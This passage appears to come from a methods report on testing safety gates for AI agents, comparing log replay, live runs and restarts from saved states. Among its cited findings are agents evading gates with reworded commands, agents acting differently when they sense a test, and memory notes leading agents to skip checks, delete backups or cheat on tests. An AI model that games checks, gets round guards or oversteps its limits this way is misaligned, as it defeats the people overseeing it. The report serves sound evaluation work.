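Most of the replayed refusals came from a rule that requires a new confirmation from the customer before each change. The ungated agent often made two changes after one "yes". A live agent that receives the refusal can ask the customer again and then make the change.

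The number of refusals was no more dependable. In the airline, replay on the ungated logs refused 228 calls and the live gate refused 226. In the shop, replay refused 159 and the live gate refused 208, which is 31% more. A tester who checked only the airline would have overestimated how well replay predicts the live count.

### Gates with nothing to block

A live test can't show whether a gate stops violations if the agent never attempts one. Reddy and colleagues tested a gate on 200 tasks from a function-calling benchmark. The gate checked that each call matched an existing tool, and it never fired. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, but a gate that never fired can't have caused the difference.

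*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* studies lessons that agents keep from earlier runs. None of its runs reached the destructive command that the guard was supposed to stop, so the experiment did not test the guard. Feeding that command directly to the guard would have shown at once whether the guard stopped it.

A low number of blocks can be a good sign, either that the agent behaves well or that the gate rarely interferes. But zero executed harm means little unless the tester also reports how many violations the agent attempted. Yu and colleagues' gated banking runs had zero executed harm, which is informative because there were 122 attempted violations.

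### Simulated customers and tools

Live runs in a benchmark usually involve simulated people. In Yu and colleagues' main airline and shop experiments, the same model played both the agent and the customer. A missing confirmation caused 61% of the gate's blocks in the airline experiments and 84% in the shop experiments, so the agent's recovery depended heavily on the customer's reply. A simulated customer answers immediately and doesn't get annoyed at having to confirm each change, whereas a real one might leave before the task is finished.

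Yu and colleagues' banking tasks had the opposite problem. The user gives one instruction and never speaks again, so no one can confirm anything. The first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation, so legitimate tasks failed. Yu and colleagues replaced that clause after looking at runs without attacks, and they acknowledge that this keeps the resulting success rate from being an independent test. A bank whose customers can confirm a payment might prefer the original rule.

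A gate's measured benefit also depends on what the simulated tools already refuse. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it, so a gate has plenty to prevent. The shop's tools reject many forbidden requests themselves. When Reddy and colleagues added gates on eight shop tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64, largely because a mistake in one rule blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. The company should expect a similarly small benefit if its database already refuses most forbidden deletions.

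The result of a live run also depends on the agent's model. Reddy and colleagues ran the same four gates with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% (95% interval for the gain, 0.4 to 20.8 points). They ran this experiment only once. On three tasks, the gates fired and the agent did worse than before, so gates that suit one model can hinder another.

### When the agent knows about the gate

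Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the stopping gate in advance. Under this announced gate, 181 of 400 runs (45%) ended in a stop. This was more than replay had predicted, although a warned agent might be expected to be more careful and trigger fewer stops. The count alone is not enough to determine why.

An agent may also realise that it is in a test, since a sandbox with invented customers, an oddly small database and a conveniently placed password can look artificial. If it then acts differently, the live run's results may not carry over to ordinary work. The announced-gate result is a reason not to assume the bias runs in any particular direction.

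Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic tasks and the same prompt planned for actual use. They can also record a gate's verdicts on real work without enforcing them, then compare how often the agent attempts violations in real work and in the sandbox. If the rates differ widely, the sandbox results need a separate justification.

### Cost and danger

Live tests are much slower than replay. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one replayed decision took an average of 3 microseconds, so 1,801 of them took about 5 milliseconds. One live airline run with the gate took 21.3 seconds. At that speed, 250 runs in sequence take about an hour and a half. Most of this time goes to the models, since runs without the gate took 20.1 seconds. Replay loses much of its speed advantage when the gate is also a model.

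Live runs can be inexpensive. Dai and Wang's cost about 16 cents each, or under $100 for all 600. Judging the results took more effort, because three reviewers each examined all 600 records. Checking the final state with a program takes less work, but the program can miss harm it wasn't written to detect, such as the payments to known recipients.

The cost of live runs grows quickly when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm from 1.0% to 0.5% of runs, the company needs about 4,700 runs under each gate. At Dai and Wang's prices and speeds, the 9,400 runs for two gates would cost about $1,500 and take around 250 hours if run one after another, not counting review.

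A live test can also cause the damage that the gate is supposed to prevent. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Before the first run, a tester therefore has to confirm that the sandbox will stay closed even if the gate fails. For the company, this means testing on a copy of the database, with passwords that don't work anywhere else and no route to the production network.

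The company would also learn little from most live runs about what its agent does after a refusal, because the gate would block something in only 13.5% of the runs in its log. At that rate, the company would need about 300 full runs to observe 40 with a block.

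## Restarting the agent from a saved state

The company's log already records the 135 points at which its gate would first block a call. A restored-state run starts at one of those points, so the tester only has to run the agent from the refusal onward. Zhao and colleagues call this targeted execution.

### From the first block to a total

The method has seven steps:

1. Replay the new gate on each logged run and find the first call it blocks.
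2. Restore the environment to its state just before that call ran.
3. Rebuild the text the agent had in front of it, including its own proposal of the call.
4. Give the agent the gate's refusal in place of the call's output.
5. Let the model continue to the end of the run with the gate still active, since the agent may try another forbidden call.
6. Score the whole run, counting any harm the agent did before the restart point.
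7. Add the harmful restored runs to the harmful runs in which the gate blocked nothing, and divide by the number of logged runs.

Suppose the company saved the states it needs, restarts all 135 runs, and finds that 27 end in harm. It can determine the outcomes of the other 865 runs from the log, and 10 of those are harmful. The harm rate under the retry gate is therefore (10 + 27)/1,000 = 3.7% (95% confidence interval about 2.6% to 5.1%). Using the log alone, the company could only narrow the rate to between 1.0% and 14.5%.

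Restarting a random sample of the 135 would also work. If the company restarted 45 and 9 ended in harm, the estimate would still be 3.7%, but the interval would widen to about 2.3% to 5.7%, even treating the shares in the log as exact. The company could also compare two refusal messages by restarting from the same saved points, without making a new log.

The same arithmetic applies to real data from Zhao and colleagues' gate 2. The log already contains 387 harmful runs in which the gate blocks nothing. In another 92 runs, the first block comes at the last permitted step, so there is nothing left to run, and 23 of these had already done harm. The other 2,837 runs with a block were restarted, and 730 of them were harmful. The harm rate is therefore (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200, or 15.8%. In about 420 of these 1,140 runs, the harm came only after the block.

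### What a saved state has to contain

The estimate is right only if a restarted agent behaves as it would in a live run that reached the same point, so the environment, the agent's context and its remaining budget must all match. If a live agent would have five steps left and the restarted one gets fifteen, the restarted agent has more chances to finish the task and to do harm. If the gate counts refusals, the restart must also restore that count.

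A snapshot of the files leaves out running programs, data held in memory, open connections and anything on other machines. If a background job started by the company's agent was still copying rows into an archive when the snapshot was taken, restoring the files would bring back the partial archive but would not restart the job.

Zhao and colleagues report that they checked each restored sandbox only by comparing its file tree with the original. In an earlier version of their protocol, restarts from later steps failed this check in all 10 trials, so they restarted only the runs blocked at the first step, which need only a fresh sandbox. They needed no snapshots for the simulated airline, because they could rebuild its booking database by repeating the logged changes.

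Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a less obvious omission. They saved 24 states in a benchmark whose simulated tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. The restored snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, but they did not record the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each restored run started that sequence from the beginning. The restored run differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 of them at a rate of 20%.

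Five copies restored from each snapshot always matched one another, so a tester who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the random sequence, all 24 restored runs matched the live ones.

A company estimating a harm rate needs tool failures to be as likely after a restart as they are live. Fresh random draws are enough for that, without this exact match. Starting every restored run from the same seed would not work, because all the runs would get the same sequence of failures. The final outcomes never differed in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, but their program simply retried failed calls, and they did not measure whether a model would behave differently.

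### Which steps to save

Zhao and colleagues saved the sandbox before every high-scoring step. The 7,200 runs produced 16,456 snapshots, which took up 441 GB. Each snapshot added about 3 seconds.

The tester needs fewer snapshots if the candidate gates differ only in their threshold. The first call such a gate blocks always scores higher than every call before it. In the invented run with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the fourth call cannot be the first one blocked, because any threshold low enough to block it would already have blocked the third. The tester can therefore skip the fourth state and still cover every threshold.

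The tester also doesn't need a snapshot at the last permitted step, since the agent could do nothing after a refusal there. If harm is the only outcome of interest, snapshots after the first harm are unnecessary too. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that 6,332 of their snapshots, or 173 GB, would have been enough. One earlier snapshot can replace several later ones, but the tester then has to rerun the steps in between.

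### Restored runs against live runs

Zhao and colleagues finalized their estimates from restored states before reading the new live results, then compared the two. The last column gives the number of model calls in the restarts as a share of the number in the live runs.

| Setting | Harm, restored-state estimate | Harm, live | Margin set in advance | Agent calls, restarts / live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
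| Bash, 14-billion-parameter agent | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2 points | 30% |
| Bash, 27-billion-parameter agent, gate 1 | 27.9% | 28.8% | 1.5 points | 8% |
| Bash, 27-billion-parameter agent, gate 2 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 1.5 points | 23% |
| Airline, 14-billion-parameter agent | 49.8% | 49.8% | 3 points | 9% |

All four estimates count as matches. Gate 1 fails Zhao and colleagues' approval rule for harm and task success, and gate 2 passes it, in both the restored runs and the live runs. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate.

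Live harm was slightly higher than the estimate in all four comparisons, though for the airline the difference was a single run. For gates 1 and 2, the 90% intervals for the difference are 0.3 to 1.4 points and 0.1 to 1.3 points, so chance does not explain these differences well. The restored runs probably understated harm a little. The error is small compared with the range of harm consistent with the log, but it makes a gate look safer than it is, and a company close to its harm limit should allow for it.

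The restarts for both gates took 31,706 agent calls, about 15% of the 204,875 calls in the live tests. This comparison overstates the savings, because the live tests used 7,200 runs per gate, more than were needed to reach the decisions. Zhao and colleagues looked for the smallest live test that would have reached both correct decisions in at least 90% of random draws from their live runs. That test needed 2,232 runs per gate, and the restarts used half as many calls as it would have. A live test with the same number of calls as the restarts would have got both decisions right only 56% of the time.

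Neither figure includes the log, which took another 102,779 calls. If a company has to make the log for this purpose, the log and the restarts together cost about two thirds as much as the full live tests and about twice as much as the smaller live test. The method saves money when the log already exists or when the company will use it to test many gates. An existing log must also come with saved states or enough detail to rebuild them.

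### When another agent has used the workspace

A saved state matters even when the agent has no earlier context to restore. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 relays in the bash sandbox. In each relay, an agent worked on a task for up to 7 steps, then a copy of it with a fresh context continued in the same workspace for up to 8 more.

The second agent broke the sandbox rules in 11.5% of relays. The rate was 17.8% when it started the same tasks in a clean workspace. When it started from a saved copy of the workspace that the first agent had left, the rate was about 11.8%, close to that in the relays.

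The second agent's context was fresh in all three conditions, so the difference came from what it found in the workspace. A clean start overstated harm here, but it could understate harm elsewhere, for instance if the first agent tends to leave passwords in files.

Testing the agents separately also doesn't show how often both break the rules in the same relay. The first agent broke them in 16.9% of relays and the second in 11.5%. If these events were independent, both would happen in about 1.9% of relays, but both happened in 8.5%, probably in part because some tasks make any agent more likely to break the rules.

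### How many restarts a decision needs

Suppose the company will approve its retry gate only if harm occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, and the true figure is 3.7%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The harm that can't be determined from the log is confined to the 13.5% of runs with a refusal. Harm occurs in 20% of those runs and would have to occur in 29.6% of them for the total to reach 5%, a gap of 0.013/0.135, or 9.6 points. Telling 20% from 29.6% takes far fewer runs than telling 3.7% from 5%.

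Imperfect restoration takes up part of that gap. Let γ be the largest possible difference between the probability of harm after a restart and the probability after the same point in a live run. Zhao and colleagues subtract it from the rate that the restarts have to rule out:

p̄ = p + (q* − q)/m − γ

Here p is the true rate of harm among the open runs, m is their share of the log, q is total harm and q* is the limit. With γ = 0.02, the company gets:

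p̄ = 0.20 + (0.05 − 0.037)/0.135 − 0.02 ≈ 0.2763

The number of runs then depends on the relative entropy, a measure of how quickly data generated at rate a become implausible under rate b:

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Let α be the highest acceptable chance of approving a gate that exceeds the limit, and β the highest acceptable chance of failing to approve this one. Any test that meets both needs, on average, at least this many runs:

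Restored runs: kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p̄)

Live runs: kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the numerator is kl(0.9, 0.05) ≈ 2.376. The denominator is kl(0.20, 0.2763) ≈ 0.01555 for restored runs and kl(0.037, 0.05) ≈ 0.001948 for live ones. The minimum is therefore about 153 restored runs or 1,220 live ones. Each restored run is also shorter because it begins partway through.

These are lower limits, and a practical test needs more runs. Zhao and colleagues analyse a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. By their formula, the test needs an average of at most about 200 restored runs or 1,550 live runs in this example.

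The calculation also assumes a log so large that its shares, 1.0% and 13.5%, are practically exact. The company's log, with only 135 open runs, is too small. A log with these shares would need more than 1,100 runs to include 153 open ones.

The result is very sensitive to the restoration error:

| Largest restoration error, γ | Minimum restored runs |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 99 |
| 2 points | 153 |
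| 5 points | 393 |
| 8 points | about 2,980 |
| 9.7 points | No number is enough |

At 8 points, the company would do better with live runs. If the error could be as large as the 9.6-point gap, a 20% harm rate after restarts could mean a live rate of 29.6%, which would put the total at the limit. Running more restarts would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

Nobody knows γ in advance, and checking the file tree doesn't measure it, but the live comparisons give a rough idea of its size. Under gate 1, restored and live harm differed by 0.84 points measured over all runs. Since the gate interrupted 14% of runs, this amounts to an average error of about 6 points per restart, although the sampling error is large. Under gate 2, the same calculation gives less than 2 points. An allowance of 2 points may therefore be too small for some gates. The averages can also hide larger errors at individual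 restart points, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Separating the refusal from the restart

If an agent behaves differently after a restart with a refusal, the cause may be the run-to-run variation that also affects live tests rather than the refusal. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this by adding a placebo.

One benchmark tests whether a model can diagnose another agent's failed run in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The diagnosing model names a step and proposes one replacement action. A program then repeats every earlier action in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that each tool output matches the recording byte for byte. It executes the replacement, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a placebo, the program restores the state before the same step and executes the agent's original action, and the agent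 continues from there five more times. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, successes due to luck would be attributed to the diagnosing model.

The placebo, which repeats the original action, has to start at the same step as the replacement because the chance of recovery changes during a run. In one failed run, the placebo succeeded in 0 of 5 continuations from step 34, 3 of 5 from step 42, and 1 of 5 from step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Since the placebo succeeded three times from that step, the replacement looks more like a harmful repair than a useless one, although five continuations are too few to be sure.

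For a gate, the placebo is to restore the state, allow the call, and let the agent continue afresh. Suppose 4 of the company's 45 mistakenly interrupted clean runs end in harm after the refusal. The refusals may not be the cause, because the company counted these runs as clean after each ended well once in the log, and a fresh continuation could end differently. If 4 also end in harm when the gate allows the call, there is no evidence that the refusals made things worse. The 3.7% estimate doesn't need a placebo, because it includes all harm under the gate, whatever its cause.

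The placebo does not show that restored runs match live ones, because both the placebo and the refusal start from a restored state. If that state lacked a background job, both runs would be affected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask for another control, in which the tester continues from the restored state with the history unchanged and compares the result with an uninterrupted live run.

How closely a restored run must match the live one depends on the claim. To claim that a particular run would have gone differently, the tester needs the restored run to repeat the live one exactly, given the same random draws. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model on a provider's servers. To claim that a rate would change, the tester can repeat both kinds of run and check that their rates agree within a margin set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want evidence that the comparison would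 detect a real fault. The company could test this by deliberately leaving something out of a snapshot.

### Changing what the agent reads

A tester can also use restored states to test which part of the agent's history affected its behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in the history should restore a state, change only that part of what the agent reads, and let the agent continue. They name four kinds of change, which the table applies to a gate's refusals.

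| Change to the history | Example with a refusal |
|---|---|
| Repair an earlier error | Remove a mistaken refusal |
| Give the same text a different source | Present the refusal as a message from the user |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the refusal with an irrelevant notice |
| Insert something that did not happen | Add a refusal where the gate had allowed the call |

The source of a text can affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate of explicit corrections changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

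Editing the history does not undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the company's agent deleted a protected table at step 6 and overwrote a backup at step 9. A tester wants to know whether blocking the deletion would have saved the backup. The tester restores the state before step 9 and edits the history so that the deletion appears as a refused call. But the table is still missing from the restored database. The agent reads that the deletion was refused, finds that its queries to the table fail, and may try to rebuild the table from the backup. A working gate would not have produced this situation, because the table would still exist.

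This test measures how the edited text affects the agent when the table is already gone. A block would also have kept the table in place, and the test doesn't measure the effect of that. That effect can be large. In *ChainSWE*, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a corrected code base, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier tasks.

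To measure the full effect of blocking the deletion, the tester has to restart before step 6 or change the database along with the history. Restarting at the gate's first block avoids a mismatch between the two, because the refused call has not run and the table is still in the database.

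## Whether one run changes the next

On Monday, the gate blocks the company's agent from deleting a protected table. On Tuesday, the agent gets a new task, and deleting a protected table would again be the quickest way to finish. The company wants to know whether being blocked on Monday makes the agent less likely to try on Tuesday.

Comparing Tuesday with Monday doesn't answer this, because the tasks differ and an agent's behaviour varies between runs anyway. The second-run effect is a difference between two versions of Tuesday. The model, task and tools are the same in both versions, which differ only in what happened on Monday or in what carried over from it. If an "attempt" means that the agent proposes a forbidden deletion in run 2, the company could ask about either of two effects:

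Effect of the block = P(attempt | gate blocked in run 1) − P(attempt | gate allowed in run 1)

Effect of the record = P(attempt | record of the block carried over) − P(attempt | record erased)

In both formulas, the tester sets the condition after the bar, and a negative result means fewer attempts. The effect of the block includes everything the block changed, such as whether the table still exists. For the effect of the record, the tables and files are the same in both versions. The tester can't observe both versions of the same Tuesday, so they must estimate each probability from many runs.

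### What can carry information

A model with frozen weights starts each run with no trace of the previous one unless something carries information across.

| Carrier | Example | What uses it in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | A note the agent wrote about the refusal | The model |
| Rule file | A line that an engineer adds to the agent's standing instructions | The model |
| Environment | Tables, files and logs left by run 1 | The model, through tool outputs |
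| Gate state | A new rule or a running count of refusals | The gate |
| Added weights | A small add-on to the model, trained on a failure in run 1 | The model |
| Saved program | A sequence of actions stored after run 1 | The software around the model |

People can also carry information between runs. If an engineer hears about Monday's block and words Tuesday's task more carefully, the agent may make fewer attempts even though it has kept nothing from Monday.

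*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) proves that one run can't affect the next unless something carries the effect over. In the proof, the tester freezes the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), erases its memory and returns the environment to the same visible starting state. The environment must also respond to each action as it did before. The first action then has the same probability distribution in both runs, because the same policy faces the same state. The environment's response therefore has the same distribution too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Single runs can still differ by chance, but the expected attempt rate is the same in both.

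Even with a carrier, one run may not change the next. The agent may never open the folder that holds a note, or it may read the note and act exactly as it would have without it.

### Why a frozen replay gives zero

The company might hope to test Tuesday cheaply. It could take a recorded Tuesday run and replay it through the gate twice, once with Monday's refusal in the history and once without. This can't measure the second-run effect, for the following reasons:

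1. The second-run effect is a difference in what the agent does in run 2.
2. Run 1 can change what the agent does only if a carrier reaches run 2 and the model, or software acting for it, uses that carrier.
3. In a frozen replay, the tester fixes run 2's states and actions in advance, so no model reads the carrier or chooses an action.
4. Both replays therefore contain the same actions, and the difference between them is zero whatever the true effect is.

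If the recorded run contains two attempted deletions, both versions contain two, so the difference is zero. It would be zero whether the refusal had no effect on real agents or stopped every later attempt, so the replay isn't evidence for either hypothesis. A tester who put the chance of an effect at 50% before the replay should still put it at 50% afterward.

Synthetic inputs don't help show whether one run changes the next. A tester could write two versions of Tuesday, one in which the agent has learned from the refusal and one in which it hasn't, but the tester would have invented the difference. The third premise stops holding once the model makes even one fresh decision with the record and one without it.

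Logs can contain evidence of whether a block changes the next run if they include live runs that followed a block and live runs that did not. Comparing these runs is an analysis of live behaviour, and it is easy to mistake the effect of the tasks for the effect of the block. Risky tasks lead to more blocks, and a risky task one day may make a risky task the next day more likely.

Trends over time have a similar problem. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering months when the company was nearing collapse. Cumulative violations rose for the agent with memory, but also for one without it, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

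To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues copied the agent's memory at several points and ran the same test messages with each copy. The agent could read the memory but not add to it. They also ran each message with no memory. Violations due to memory became more common as the memory grew.

Their scoring would not suit a company that hopes a block makes its agent safer. They count a violation as memory-induced only if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. They don't subtract cases where only the run without memory was unsafe, so their measure can't show that memory made an agent safer.

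### When run 1 changes the gate

Replay can show one kind of causal effect between runs. Suppose the company's gate responds to a blocked deletion by forbidding all changes to table structure for a week. The tester works out the gate's state after a Monday with the block and after a Monday without it, then runs both versions on the same recorded Tuesday command, such as one that renames a column. If only the version with Monday's block refuses the command, the block caused that refusal, because nothing else differed. For a gate written as ordinary code, one such comparison is enough.

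The agent's proposal was the same both times, so this effect is on the gate's verdict. Unless the gate is a stopping gate, the replay doesn't establish how Tuesday's run ends.

*SafeCoEvo* (2026) revises both the guard and the agent's memory between runs, so either change could explain a drop in harm. Replaying the same actions through the old and new guards would isolate the guard's effect, but measuring the memory's effect requires running the agent.

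*SafeCoEvo* also restricts what the memory may record after the guard blocks an action. A lesson must not teach the agent to reach the same result through another tool or route, or treat the block alone as proof that the guard was too strict. Without such limits, a record of the refusal might make the agent better at getting past the gate in a later run.

### An experiment that could show the effect

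The company can measure the effect of the record with live runs in a sandbox:

1. Run the agent on a first task until the gate blocks a forbidden deletion. Let the run finish, and let the agent write whatever notes it normally writes.
2. Save the complete state and make three copies. Leave the record of the block in one copy, erase it from another, and replace it in the third with an unrelated note of equal length.
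3. Start the agent on a second task in which a forbidden deletion is tempting, choosing the copy at random.
4. Repeat this with many first runs and many second tasks.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which copy each run used count the attempts, blocks, executed harm and completed tasks.

Suppose the agent attempts a deletion in 20 of 100 runs with the record, 35 of 100 with the unrelated note and 40 of 100 with the record erased. The record's content accounts for a drop of 15 percentage points, and the presence of any note accounts for 5. Without the runs that used the unrelated note, the company would attribute the whole 20-point drop to the record's content.

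Counting blocks can't replace counting attempts here. Suppose the gate blocks something in 36 of 100 runs when the record is erased and in 10 of 100 when it is carried over. If attempts fell from 40 to 11, the agent became more careful. If attempts stayed at 40, the agent switched to forms of the command that the gate misses, and harm went up.

The clearest measure is whether the agent makes an attempt before the first block in run 2, because after that block the new refusal also affects what it does. *LEANGUARD* reports a drop in blocked calls, but the drop came from feedback within the same run, so it isn't evidence that one run affects a later one.

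To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attempts from 40% to 20%, the company needs about 82 second runs per copy. If ordinary tasks lead to attempts only 10% of the time, detecting a drop to 5% takes about 435 per copy. Both figures apply only if the runs are independent. A hundred second runs that all start from the same first run test only one note, so they reveal little about the effect of notes on refusals in general.

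The tester also has to check that erasing the record worked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies memory systems in which a withdrawn record can still influence the agent. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when no rule in the prompt opposed it. When the prompt forbade deleting a backup without written approval, they still chose to delete it in 46.1%. Marking a note as withdrawn may not stop it from influencing the agent, so the tester should inspect the text that reaches the model in run 2, as well as making the checks on restored states described earlier.

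The company can measure the effect of the block itself by choosing at random whether the gate blocks or allows the deletion in run 1. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would call this effect a total effect.

### Notes can have large effects

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which the first run contained a user's complaint instead of a block. An agent working on a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, the agent then received a simulated high-stakes task that called for a check before acting. It started that session with either no memory, a transcript of the first session, or its own note.

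Without memory, the agents skipped the check and acted in under 1% of runs. When the agents had their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Transcripts raised the rate less than notes did in all eight comparisons, to between 10% and 60%. There was no control with an unrelated note of equal length, but extra text alone is unlikely to explain increases this large.

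The notes had more effect partly because the agents often turned a one-time request into a standing rule. A model judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But these ratings did not consistently predict how often the agent would act unsafely, so to measure a second-run effect, a company has to run an agent with the notes, not just read them.

Liang and colleagues also kept first sessions in which the agent wrote no note, and counted them at the no-memory rate. The company should do the same. If it drops those runs, it measures the effect of having a note about the block, which will usually be larger than the effect of giving the agent a memory it may or may not use.

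The effect also depends on the model. In another experiment, the first task legitimately required updating an outdated software test. In the second, the tests contradicted the specification, so passing them meant cheating. Notes from the first task raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Claude Fable 5's.

### Lessons and placebo notes

A lesson may improve an agent's work for reasons unrelated to the failure that prompted it. Someone has to write several versions of the lesson and keep the best, which can help even if the writer never reads about a failure. Simply adding text to the prompt can also change the agent's behaviour.

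Mitra and Saluja (2026) separated these explanations in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*. Their agent was an open model with 9 billion parameters, and a larger model wrote two sets of notes for it. The larger model used the same procedure for both sets, writing notes and keeping the better ones, and both times it had the rules the agent was supposed to follow. It based one set on records of the agent's mistakes. For the other set, the researchers replaced those records with a fixed sentence.

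They first tested the notes on 2,997 generated customer-service conversations, each stopped at a single decision.

| Notes given to the agent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Written without the agent's mistakes | 76.8% |
| Written from the agent's mistakes | 80.9% |

Access to the mistakes added 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7). A comparison against having no notes would have shown a gain of 10.5 points, 2.6 times as large, and made all of it look like an effect of the lessons.

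These were single fresh decisions, so the agent never had to deal with the consequences. In full simulated retail conversations, the agent succeeded in 82.9% of runs without notes and 81.6% with the lessons. The difference was −1.3 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +3.3, so the experiment did not show a gain, but a small gain or loss is still possible.

The lessons did change one behaviour they targeted. The agent changed the items in an order before changing the address in six conversations without the lessons, and never did so with them. A lesson can therefore change a particular action in the second run without visibly changing the share of completed tasks. For a gate, the company should measure attempts at the blocked action directly.

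Mitra and Saluja also tested notes on new tasks from a function-calling benchmark. A placebo note, which told the agent only that it could call the functions provided and should handle each request, raised the score by 4.5 points over no note (interval 0.7 to 8.4). The lessons written from mistakes raised it by about 0.5 points, and the best lesson from the search without mistakes lowered it by about 0.3. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

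The placebo's lead is weak evidence that it was better than the lessons. Mitra and Saluja had not planned that comparison and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Reviewers also judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, mostly because the benchmark marked correct answers wrong. On the remaining items, the placebo's gain was 3.4 points, and the interval included zero. But the result is a good reason to compare a lesson with a neutral note as well as with no note.

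The content of a model's history can greatly affect its behavior even when the length stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues on repeated games in which players can cooperate or cheat. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds of matching length raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.

### Rerunning only the failures

Testers often rerun failed tasks with a lesson added. The results will probably improve even if the lesson has no effect, because some of the original failures were bad luck.

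In the company's log, 100 of 1,000 runs contained a forbidden deletion. If every task had the same 10% chance of leading to one, rerunning those 100 tasks would produce only about 10 deletions. A tester who had added a lesson before the reruns would see a 90% drop that the lesson didn't cause. If the same 100 tasks always led to a deletion, rerunning them without a lesson would produce 100. The actual number is probably between 10 and 100, and the company can find it by rerunning the same tasks without the lesson.

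Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) include a control of this kind in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. After a failure, their agent writes a lesson and trains a small adapter, a set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions, where the base agent had failed 101 of 165 tasks. The agent was then given the failed tasks again several times, with up to two full tries each time. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages.

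| Of 101 earlier failures | Base agent | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first new encounter | 22 | 28 |
| Solved at the first and second | 10 (9.9%) | 22 (21.8%) |
| Solved at all three | 7 | 20 |

In the main GAIA test, adapters recovered 21 earlier failures and a final try with the adapter removed recovered another seven, so at least some of the 28 successes did not come from a lesson. The base agent, which had no lessons, solved 22 of its own earlier failures at the first new encounter. Without this control, a tester might have credited the lessons with all 28 successes, when the two groups differed by only six.

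The lessons had a larger effect on whether the agent could repeat a success. With them, the agent repeated 22 of its 28 successes at the second encounter, while the base agent repeated only 10 of its 22. This is good evidence that the adapters carried something useful from one run to the next, at least for the task each adapter came from. Kansal and colleagues also found that the agent did worse with an adapter meant for a different task than with no adapter.

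Choosing the best of several lessons inflates that lesson's measured benefit, just as choosing the best of many thresholds inflates the threshold's score. In Mitra and Saluja's function-calling experiment, one lesson raised the score by 4.9 points on the tasks they used to select it but lowered it by 0.3 points on new tasks.

### Removing a fix

A company can test whether it still needs a rule it adopted after a past failure by taking the rule out. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, did this with a personal repository that several AI agents edited every day. For each of five past failures, he made one copy of the repository from just before the fix and another with only that fix added. Both copies had the same neutral change message, so the agent couldn't tell from the history which one it was in. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then tried the original task three times in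 each copy.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Check before saving to the repository | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that someone had since reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Check before saving to the repository | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved work | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
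| Overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

Only the outdated counts came back when the fix was missing. With the fix in place, the agent still tried to save outdated counts, but the check blocked the attempt and listed the errors, and the agent corrected them. The earlier failure had led to a new rule in the check, which changed the later run without improving the agent's first attempt. A frozen replay of that attempt with and without the new rule could have shown the change in the check's verdict, but not the agent's correction.

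The evidence is also thin. One run with the fix never did the task because another rule required the agent to put urgent deadlines first. Of the remaining five runs, all three without the fix failed and neither of the two with it did. The one-sided p-value is 0.10, the lowest possible for five runs split this way.

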